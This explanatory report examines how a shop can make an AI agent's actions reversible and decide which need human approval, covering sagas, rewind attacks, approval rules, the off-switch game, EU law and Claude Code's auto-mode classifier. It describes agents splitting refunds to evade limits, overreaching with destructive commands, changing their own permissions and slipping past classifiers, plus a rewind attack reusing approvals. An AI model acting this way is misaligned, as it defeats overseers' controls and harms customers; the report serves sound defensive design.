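Backups help only if the action that destroys the data doesn't also destroy the backups. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google kept copies in more than one region, but the deletion removed those too. UniSuper also had backups outside Google Cloud, but its members still couldn't see their balances for a few weeks.

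A backup can also fail. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown", according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). After investigating, TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup and said no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 was investigating its own program, but the only evidence that an agent was involved comes from *Aftonbladet*'s unnamed sources.

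The backup should have made the deletion of the edit a minor problem, no matter who deleted it. The raw footage survived, so the producers could cut the series again, but the premiere moved from November 22 to 2027.

The shop can check whether its backups work by restoring one to a spare machine and looking for last week's orders. The test should assume that the original volume and everything on it are gone, because a backup stored there would seem to work if the volume were still available. The engineer should record how long the restoration took and how old the newest usable copy is. PocketOS's first recovery was missing three months of data.

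### Compensating transactions

Some jobs consist of several steps with different companies, and no single backup covers them all. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for long database jobs of this kind. It divides a job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each of which either happens completely or not at all. Each step has a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, that reverses its effect as far as the business is concerned. If a step fails after *k* steps have succeeded, the system compensates for those in reverse order:

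*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Say a customer wants to exchange the broken coffee machine for a better model that costs $100 more. The agent reserves the new machine, books a courier for $20, charges the customer $100 and emails a confirmation. If the card payment fails, the system cancels the courier for a $5 fee and then releases the reserved machine. The exchange is R2 rather than R1 because undoing it costs the shop $5. The email goes last because it has no compensation, and no later step can then fail and make it untrue.

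While a saga is running, other people can see its half-finished state. Another customer may find the reserved machine out of stock and buy one elsewhere, and canceling the reservation later won't bring that customer back.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. The system records each step, what depends on it and how to compensate for it, and keeps this record outside the models' working memory. In one test, a flight delay disrupted a family's plan for Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7 drew up a new schedule that left the oven unattended, although the instructions forbade it. SagaLLM instead returns to the last saved state and replans with the original constraints. These planning exercises from March 2025 show that a separate record helps a model keep track of its constraints, but they don't show how often compensation works with real airlines and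 hotels.

Kang and colleagues compared their reversibility gate with a simplified version of this approach, which relies on a list of compensating actions. Both raised most models' scores on airline tasks and lowered most models' scores on retail tasks. The gate finds a way to undo an action but doesn't carry it out, and Kang and colleagues describe that undo as a hypothesis rather than proof that recovery will succeed.

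### When the agent doesn't know what it has done

Until recently, researchers rarely measured whether agents could recover. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that 27 dealt with rollback and none measured recovery.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured one common failure, in which an agent's payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. To the agent, this looks the same as a failed payment. The study ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation, using two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On the tasks they completed normally, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time when the confirmation was lost.

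Retrying after an error, the usual response, duplicated an outside effect in 53.3% of trials. An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the server recognize a repeat and ignore it. With keys, the agents recovered every time on the three tasks whose servers supported them, including a wire transfer. But most of the twelve tasks had no such support, and duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of trials overall. The agent's own log hardly helped, because it could record that the agent had sent the payment but not whether it had arrived.

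Newer commercial models showed the same gap between normal and faulted runs. Even a better model can't determine from a missing confirmation whether a payment went through, so the shop should choose a payment service that accepts idempotency keys, or have the agent look up the payment before it retries or compensates.

Rewinding the agent can cause the same trouble. Many agent programs let users return an agent to an earlier point and continue from there, which restores the agent's memory but not the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes, after which the program rewinds it to just before the transfer. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob has $1,000. In the paper's experiments, all ten rewinds led to a duplicate, while ten runs without a rewind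 produced none. Bob could cause the crash on purpose if he controlled one of the agent's tools.

A rewind can also bring back a used approval. Suppose the support manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. Zheng and colleagues succeeded with this attack in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but it failed when the server also kept a list of used approvals.

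One proposal is to record each irreversible action outside the agent. After a rewind, a second model would compare new calls with that record, return the old result for a repeat, and stop a call that differed in substance. This proposal had not yet been built or tested. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and its working environment together, and keeps notes from the abandoned attempt. These notes might remind an agent that it has already made a payment, but they wouldn't get the money back.

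### Undo keeps data that somebody wanted gone

Keeping old data costs storage, though often not much. Thirty nightly copies of a 50-gigabyte database take up 1.5 terabytes.

Reversible deletion makes privacy harder to protect because the data still exists. If the shop hides a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it and keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, the last copy disappears about 60 days after the deletion. A thief who breaks in on day 50 can still steal it. When customers ask the shop to erase their data, it may prefer a separate permanent deletion that always needs a person's approval. It also needs a list of erased customers, stored apart from the backups, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring their data back unnoticed.

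### Does easy undo make people careless?

People may check less when they think they can undo a mistake. The shop's manager might stop reading deletion requests once she knows about the soft delete, and more of the agent's mistakes would then get through.

Whether this cancels out the benefit depends on how often undo fails. Let *H* be the harm from a mistake that nobody can undo, *c* the cost of undoing one, and *q* the share of mistakes for which the undo fails. With undo available, the average mistake costs *c* + *qH* instead of *H*, so the shop is still better off unless the number of mistakes grows by a factor of more than

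*H* / (*c* + *qH*)

If a lost customer history costs $10,000, an undo costs $50 and undo fails 5% of the time, the shop could make about 18 times as many mistakes before it lost more money than it would without the undo. If undo fails half the time, it could make only about twice as many. The risk that an undo makes people careless is therefore a serious objection mainly when people trust an undo that doesn't work. Crane told ABC News that he "thought we were protected".

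The manager's attention also matters less when an action can be undone. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. At the shop, the agent could hide a customer's record without asking anyone, but erasing it before the 30 days are up would take a separate request to the engineer.

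## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

Once the shop has made its agent's actions as reversible as it can, it has to decide which of them still need a person's approval. It should require approval only where a review prevents more loss than it causes.

### A rule for requiring approval

Suppose the agent proposes an action that has a probability *p* of being wrong. A wrong action causes a loss *L*, and the shop can recover a share *r* of it. A right action brings a benefit *B*. If the agent acts alone, the shop gains on average

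(1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

Now add an approver. She stops a share *d* of the wrong actions but also refuses a share *f* of the right ones, and her review costs *c*, including the cost of the delay. The average gain becomes

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)*L* − *c*

This is larger than the first amount, so the agent should ask, when

*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

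The left side is the loss the approver prevents, and the right side is the cost of her review plus the benefit lost when she blocks good actions.

Suppose a review takes 90 seconds of a manager's time at $40 an hour, and she wrongly refuses 2% of good actions, each worth $10. The right side then comes to about $1.20. The table shows the left side for three actions, calculated from invented error rates.

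| Action | *p* | *d* | *r* | *L* | Loss prevented by review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.5 | $40 | $0.14 | Agent alone |
| Delete records permanently | 0.002 | 0.7 | 0 | $50,000 | $70 | Ask |
| Delete the same records with a soft delete | 0.002 | 0.7 | 0.99 | $50,000 | $0.70 | Agent alone |

The agent is one-fifth as likely to be wrong about the deletion as about the refund, but reviewing the deletion prevents 500 times as much loss. The soft delete removes 99% of that loss, so the agent no longer needs approval. This depends on the restore command working. If the shop could recover less than about 98% of the loss, the agent would again need to ask under the rule.

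With the refund's error rates, approval becomes worthwhile at about $340. The shop's $50 limit would make sense only if about 7% of refunds near that amount were wrong. That could happen if fraudsters learned the limit and started claiming $49.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule applies an approach from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which proposed that software should choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz tried this in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked the user first, or did nothing.

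Two thresholds separate these options. For example, a customer who writes to the shop, "Please remove me," may want the agent to delete her account or just to take her off the mailing list. Suppose deleting the account is worth $10 if she wants that and costs $500 if she doesn't. Asking her is worth $8 if she wants a deletion and costs $2 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth zero either way. The agent should ask once the probability that she wants a deletion passes 20%, and delete without asking only above 99.6%. If a soft delete cuts the cost of a wrong deletion to $5, the second threshold drops to 60%.

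Horvitz pointed out that the thresholds change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Designers and users can also set thresholds directly, without estimating utilities, as LookOut allowed. But setting a threshold by feel is riskier when the action is irreversible. LookOut only prepared appointments that the user could correct before saving, so its wrong guesses did little harm.

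### Where the rule fails

The shop doesn't know *p*. If the agent has made 500 deletions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. For the permanent deletion in the table, this uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because approval is worthwhile unless the agent is wrong less than once in about 29,000 deletions. To show the agent was that reliable, the shop would need about 87,000 deletions without a mistake. Even then, an update to the model or a new kind of fraud could make the record irrelevant.

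The detection rate *d* also varies. Approval fatigue lowers it as the number of requests grows, so a request that barely passes the rule can make the approver worse at judging all the others.

The rule also compares only two options, asking and acting alone, and sometimes both are bad. In the permanent deletion example, the approver misses 30% of the wrong actions, and these misses cost the shop an average of $30 per deletion. If a correct deletion is worth only $10, the shop loses about $21 each time even with a review, so it shouldn't let the agent propose these deletions at all.

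For catastrophic losses, it is safer to set a maximum loss that the agent may risk, whatever the estimate of *p*. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake that would destroy the whole business, worth $3 million. By the rule, a review prevents $2.10 of loss, which makes this action look only slightly more worrying than a large refund. Averages are a poor guide here because a bankrupt shop can't make up the loss on its next thousand orders, as it could after a bad refund. Also, no record of past actions would be long enough to support the one-in-a-million estimate.

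Finally, the loss may fall on someone other than the shop. If the agent emails a customer's address to a former partner who is stalking her, the shop may only have to apologize and give her a voucher. *L* has to include her loss as well as the shop's, or the rule will tend to let the agent send such emails alone.

### The value of waiting

Even an action with a positive expected value can be worth postponing if it is irreversible and more information is on the way, as Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. If people wait a year, they can still develop it, but they can't undo development. Henry showed that someone who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible options too often.

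For example, the shop could save $200 by deleting some old backups today. There is a 10% chance that it will need them in a legal dispute, and losing them would then cost $1,500. Deleting them today is worth $200 − $150 = $50 on average, so it looks like a good idea.

But suppose the shop will know within a month whether there is a dispute. Keeping the backups for that month reduces the saving by $20, to $180. There is a 90% chance that the shop can then delete them safely; otherwise it keeps them and saves nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $162 on average, or $112 more than deleting today.

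The gain comes entirely from what the shop learns during the month. If nobody checks for a dispute, the shop will delete the backups anyway and will have wasted $20. A delay before an irreversible action is useful only if someone will review the action or new facts are likely to arrive.

### When an agent gains by deferring to a person

An approver's answer also gives the agent new information, which suggests that an agent with the right goal would want to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this is true. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The robot tries to maximize what the person gains but is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person gains nothing if the robot is switched off.

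If the person always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting. It gains whenever it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because the person will stop the action if it is harmful and allow it otherwise.

Suppose the agent believes an action has a 90% chance of being worth $10 to the shop and a 10% chance of costing it $50. Acting at once is worth $9 − $5 = $4 on average. Waiting for a manager who always judges correctly is worth $9, since she blocks the harmful case. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only $2, so acting at once is better for the shop.

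Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

They also derived an exact condition for when the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting is

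Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the probability that the person allows the action, and *π*′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting when it is very unsure and the person's decisions closely follow the action's real value, but loses when it is fairly sure and the person often overrides it for no good reason.

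If acting at once looks worthwhile on average, the agent in the game gains from waiting when *pdL* > (1 − *p*)*fB*. This is the approval rule when review is free and nobody can recover the loss.

Later work reached similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance of uncertainty that the original result requires. A robot that is too certain and knows the person is irrational has less reason to accept being switched off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is hardly useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns about the person's preferences from signals. When the person reasons imperfectly, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

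These results don't prove that a real agent will defer, because they concern an agent that pursues the person's interests and correctly represents its own uncertainty. The shop can't confirm that its language model does either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there were other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it could and then decide for itself. So the shop needs a rule that holds even if the agent has no reason to follow it.

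### Dividing the actions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three tiers of human oversight, based on an action's impact and reversibility, in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed, and needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS warns that applying the same oversight to every action either slows routine work or lets a serious decision through unchecked.

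The shop needs a few more distinctions among irreversible actions, because giving a wrong delivery date and destroying a backup shouldn't need the same approval.

| Who decides | Which actions | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | R0, and R1 if a mistake does little harm before someone repairs it | Look up an order, correct an internal note, save a draft |
| Agent, with notice | R1 or cheap R2, if someone must spot a mistake in time | Hide a customer's record for 30 days, book a courier |
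| Standing permission | Any class, if each mistake is small and a limit covers the total | Refund up to $50, send delivery dates |
| One approval | R2 to R4, if the approval rule favors asking | Refund $400, order $10,000 of coffee machines, erase one record early |
| Two approvals | R3 or R4, if the loss could threaten the business | Erase many customers' records, delete old backups |
| Never the agent | Actions that remove the controls on the agent, or that the law reserves for people | Change its own permissions, approve its own requests, erase the activity log |

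The order for coffee machines needs approval even though the agent can cancel it for $1,000. If the order has a 1% chance of being a mistake and the approver catches 70% of mistakes, a review prevents $7 of loss on average, well above what the review costs.

Delivery-date emails are R4, but the shop can give standing permission for them if the agent uses a separate tool with a fixed template. The agent picks the customer's order, and an ordinary program fills in the delivery date and the customer's email address. This does not apply to an agent that can write anything to anyone, because the same permission would let it send a customer's private data to a stranger.

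Two approvals take twice the effort, and the second helps only if that person catches mistakes that the first one misses.

### Limits on the total

To limit harm that builds up over many actions, Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an *irreversibility budget* as part of a framework for military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0, for something like reading a database, to 1, for something like authorizing the release of a weapon. The scores take account of how many people or systems the action affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. The system adds them up:

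*I*(*t*) = *ι*(*a*₁) + *ι*(*a*₂) + … + *ι*(*a*ₜ)

When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. It must also show its planned calls and how much of the budget they will use, so the commander can step in before the total reaches the limit.

Several agents can share a budget. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each and a combined limit of 25, so they can't all use their full individual limits. A drone that misses a scheduled check-in with its operator can take only reversible actions until contact resumes. The example is a written scenario rather than an experiment, and Sahoo says the measures still need calibration.

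As written, the formula counts a call after the agent has made it, so an agent with a total of 4.9 could take an action that scores 1 and stop only at 5.9. To prevent this, the program should add the next call's score to the total before running the call.

The shop would also need different units. If every email scored 1, the agent would use up a budget of 5 early in the morning. A limit in dollars works better for refunds. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the agent could issue 20 refunds of $49, and the next one would go to the manager. At worst, the shop would lose $980 in a day instead of $14,700.

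An agent can also get around a limit by splitting a large action into small ones. It might try to refund $400, get a refusal, and then issue eight refunds of $50. It may not intend to cheat, only to finish its task, and find that the smaller calls work. The shop can prevent this by limiting the total for each order and each customer as well as for each call. The limits also have to cover all copies of the agent combined, or two copies could refund twice as much.

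If a $1,000 daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. Limiting the total over any 24-hour period prevents this.

Sahoo describes attackers who deliberately trigger an agent's restrictions so that it stops being useful. Someone could send the shop 20 false claims at dawn and leave honest customers waiting for the manager all day. A separate limit for each customer makes this harder, though the attacker could still open many accounts.

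### When waiting does the damage

Delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when the server's disk fills up at night. If the shop loses $600 an hour in orders and the engineer takes two hours to answer, asking costs $1,200. The agent could delete temporary files at once, with a 2% chance of deleting something worth $5,000. Under the approval rule, a review would prevent an expected loss of only $70, which is less than the $1,200 cost of asking, so the agent should delete the files without waiting.

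The agent should still choose the most reversible action that stops the damage. Moving the files to a spare disk frees as much space as deleting them, and the engineer can move them back in the morning. If a thief is using stolen payment credentials, suspending payments is safer than trying to cancel individual transactions.

The agent shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as an emergency, because an attacker could send it a message claiming there is one. The shop can require a signal from a disk monitor that the agent can't change. It can also decide beforehand which emergency actions to allow, set a limit on each, and have the engineer review them the next day.

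If no emergency rule applies and the approver doesn't answer, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer after a set time or falling back to a safe default, so that the agent doesn't stall indefinitely. The safe default depends on the situation. For military agents, Sahoo lists returning to base, holding position and powering down as possible safe behaviors, but a drone in flight can't safely power down.

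### How much should people have to approve?

One policy is to require approval for every consequential step, since nobody knows in advance which step will go wrong. This soon produces a lot of requests, as Waghmare and Sufi's replay showed. Asking only about irreversible calls would produce far fewer. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible held for the shop, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would send eight requests a day. The true number would probably be higher, because this agent sends so many emails.

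Another policy is to let the agent work while people watch and step in when necessary. People make far fewer decisions this way, but they need time to react. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Watching offers little protection against an action that fast unless the system has a veto window or a way to undo the action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out some agents altogether. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they describe five levels of agent according to how much the model controls:

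| What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|
| Produces output that doesn't affect the program's course | Everything |
| Chooses between paths in the program | How each function works |
| Chooses a tool and its arguments | Which functions the program carries out |
| Decides which steps to take and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

They oppose the last kind, defined as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that risk rises as people give up control. Steps that seem safe separately can combine into something harmful, and an agent that writes new code may get around a safeguard in a way its developers didn't foresee. They compare benefits and risks for 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, and find no clear benefit from full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems,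 which leave people some control.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe opposing views. Some researchers think fully autonomous systems would help people understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Others want to build artificial general intelligence, which may have to be autonomous, and expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

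Their case is based on a review of research and existing products, so it doesn't show how often agents at each level cause accidents. The levels also don't measure how much harm an agent can do. An agent that only chooses tools and arguments can leak a customer's address, which can't be undone, while an agent that writes code to run on an isolated copy of the database can do little damage.

Still, authority is harder to divide when an agent can write and run any code on the live server. The shop can list the actions its agent's tools accept and decide who must approve each one, but it can't make such a list for arbitrary code. It could let the agent write and run code on a copy of the server, and require the engineer to approve the code before it runs anywhere else. The shop could combine this rule with approval for permanent deletions and a veto window for refunds.

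### What European law requires

European law limits which decisions an agent may make alone. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law that protects the person's rights authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that organizations relying on an exception must have safeguards, which may include the right to have a human intervene.

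Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how a decision affects someone, so it can cover decisions that are easy to reverse. If the agent refuses to let a customer pay for a coffee machine in installments, the article may apply even though the shop could change its mind the next day. It would not apply to deleting the shop's sales reports, even if nobody could restore them. Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid the article. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

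The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi then reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the change. In June 2026, the Council and the European Parliament had not begun negotiating over the proposal, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The United Kingdom has already replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

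Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that only handles orders and refunds probably isn't high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state.

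This is closer to keeping people able to intervene than to requiring approval for every step. But being able to reverse an output doesn't help when the action is irreversible, so effective oversight has to come before the action. A stop button can also leave a job half finished, for example if someone presses it after the shop has charged a customer but before it has reserved the machine.

There is no settled way to check compliance with oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments on how well oversight works. Finding out whether operators press a stop button in time takes an experiment, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

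Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI systems in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market by the date that applies to them generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

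Under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law specifies "natural persons", so an AI agent can't be one of the two. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that they may work for the same organization and that one may be the person operating the system. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

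## How current AI agents divide permissions

Developers of AI agents have already made these choices, so the shop can start from their rules. Most published rules are for coding agents, which edit a project's files and run commands on a computer. The shop's engineer might use a coding agent to maintain the database and web server.

The table compares three agents. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex is OpenAI's. PegasusAI Studio, built at four American universities, helps scientists run large computations on shared machines. The entries come from Anthropic's current documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026, and *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026).

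| Agent and mode | Runs without asking | Asks a person | Blocks | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Reading files | Most edits, commands and network use | Whatever a "deny" rule names | The user, within limits that administrators set |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading, edits inside the project, and actions that a second model allows | Deleting critical folders, whatever an "ask" rule names, and after repeated blocks | Actions that the second model judges too risky | The user; administrators can switch the mode off |
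| Codex, default settings | Reading, and edits and commands inside the project folder | Edits elsewhere, network access, and tools labeled destructive | Inside the workspace, changes to version history and Codex's own settings | The user, within limits that administrators set |
| PegasusAI Studio, default level | Reading, and edits inside the user's workflow and data folders | Writing elsewhere, and every submission of a computation | Whatever the user's own account can't do | The user, for routine commands; the institution can disable any agent |

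Except for Manual mode, these arrangements let the agent edit freely inside a chosen folder and require approval for most actions outside it. This boundary roughly separates actions that can be undone from those that can't. Version control keeps earlier copies of a project's files, while nobody can recall data that has left the machine. But a file that was never saved to the version history has no earlier copy to restore, even if it is inside the folder.

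### Claude Code's six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, including manual and auto. A third allows file edits and simple file commands without asking the user, and a planning mode normally blocks all edits until the user approves a plan. The last two are for unattended work. One blocks any action that wasn't approved beforehand, and the other skips nearly all checks, so Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

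Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. It became the starting mode on most individual and team plans in August and on every plan by November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This applies only to sessions with a person at the keyboard. Automated runs still start in Manual mode, where a call that needs approval fails unless somebody has arranged approval in advance.

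Users can switch modes with a keystroke, but not by asking Claude. A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or the mode that skips checks, so a downloaded project can't loosen the rules for whoever opens it. Auto mode also treats Claude typing commands into its own interface as a violation. These measures address the O'Hara problem, in which the agent can change its own permissions.

By default, Claude Code does not automatically approve, in any mode, a command that it recognizes as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk. In auto mode, the approval request on the terminal expires after two minutes, and Claude Code treats no response as a refusal. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands, and other programs can delete the same folders.

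### How auto mode decides

Each action in auto mode goes through up to three steps, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out:

1. **Safe tools and existing rules.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do actions that the user has approved in advance, except that auto mode suspends approvals broad enough to run any program.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These run without review because the user can inspect them later through version control. Claude Code's own settings and some other sensitive files are exceptions.
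3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a *classifier*, a second language model that replaces the human approver.

The classifier works in two stages. First, it gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass. If it blocks one, it evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent's arguments, or instructions hidden in a web page, from influencing it to make a bad decision. The drawback is that the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

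By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The list changes; in March, it included pushing directly to a project's main branch, which the current rules allow.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

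### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's March tests measured both of an approver's errors:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Misses a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

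With only 52 cases, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

The second stage removes most of the false refusals but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. If one proposed action in 1,000 is bad and wrongly blocking a good one costs $1, then at these error rates the first stage alone is better when a bad action costs more than about $780. The second stage is therefore reasonable for ordinary coding, but if the shop built a similar gate for permanent deletions, it should send everything the first stage flags to a person.

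In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the vague request as permission. A request to "tidy up the backups" could lead to the same mistake.

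Anthropic's current rules are stricter about consent. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched all checks off, but arguably worse for someone who reads each request carefully. It says the mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and repeated in August that people should review important changes to live systems themselves.

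### Later tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks whose purpose was clear but whose target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier, and agents often used such edits when the usual command was unavailable. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

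These tasks target a known weakness, so the 81% is not an estimate of the everyday miss rate. Anthropic has also changed the classifier's model and rules since then. But the result suggests that people should name exactly what they want deleted.

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approvers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who weren't told which behavior the study measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

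The testers in this comparison approved nearly everything, as Claude Code users do with at least 93% of requests, and they had no projects of their own at stake. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Having an inattentive person review what the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89% to only 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

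Auto mode does much worse when a harmless-looking command runs a harmful program. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?*, using Claude Code's permission system with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. The results are therefore better evidence about the design than about the product as sold.

| Setup | Harmful outcomes in 682 general tasks | Harmful outcomes in 102 tasks with hidden harm |
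|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Auto mode with its classifier replaced by Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues built Caper, which judges a command by its effects rather than its text. It runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, lists the effects and asks a model whether they fit the user's request. If they do, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the copy from before the command. In one test, a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it, but Caper blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

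This method also uses the staging copy, but a model, not the engineer, compares the two versions. It works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so the shop could test a database change this way, but not a refund or an email.

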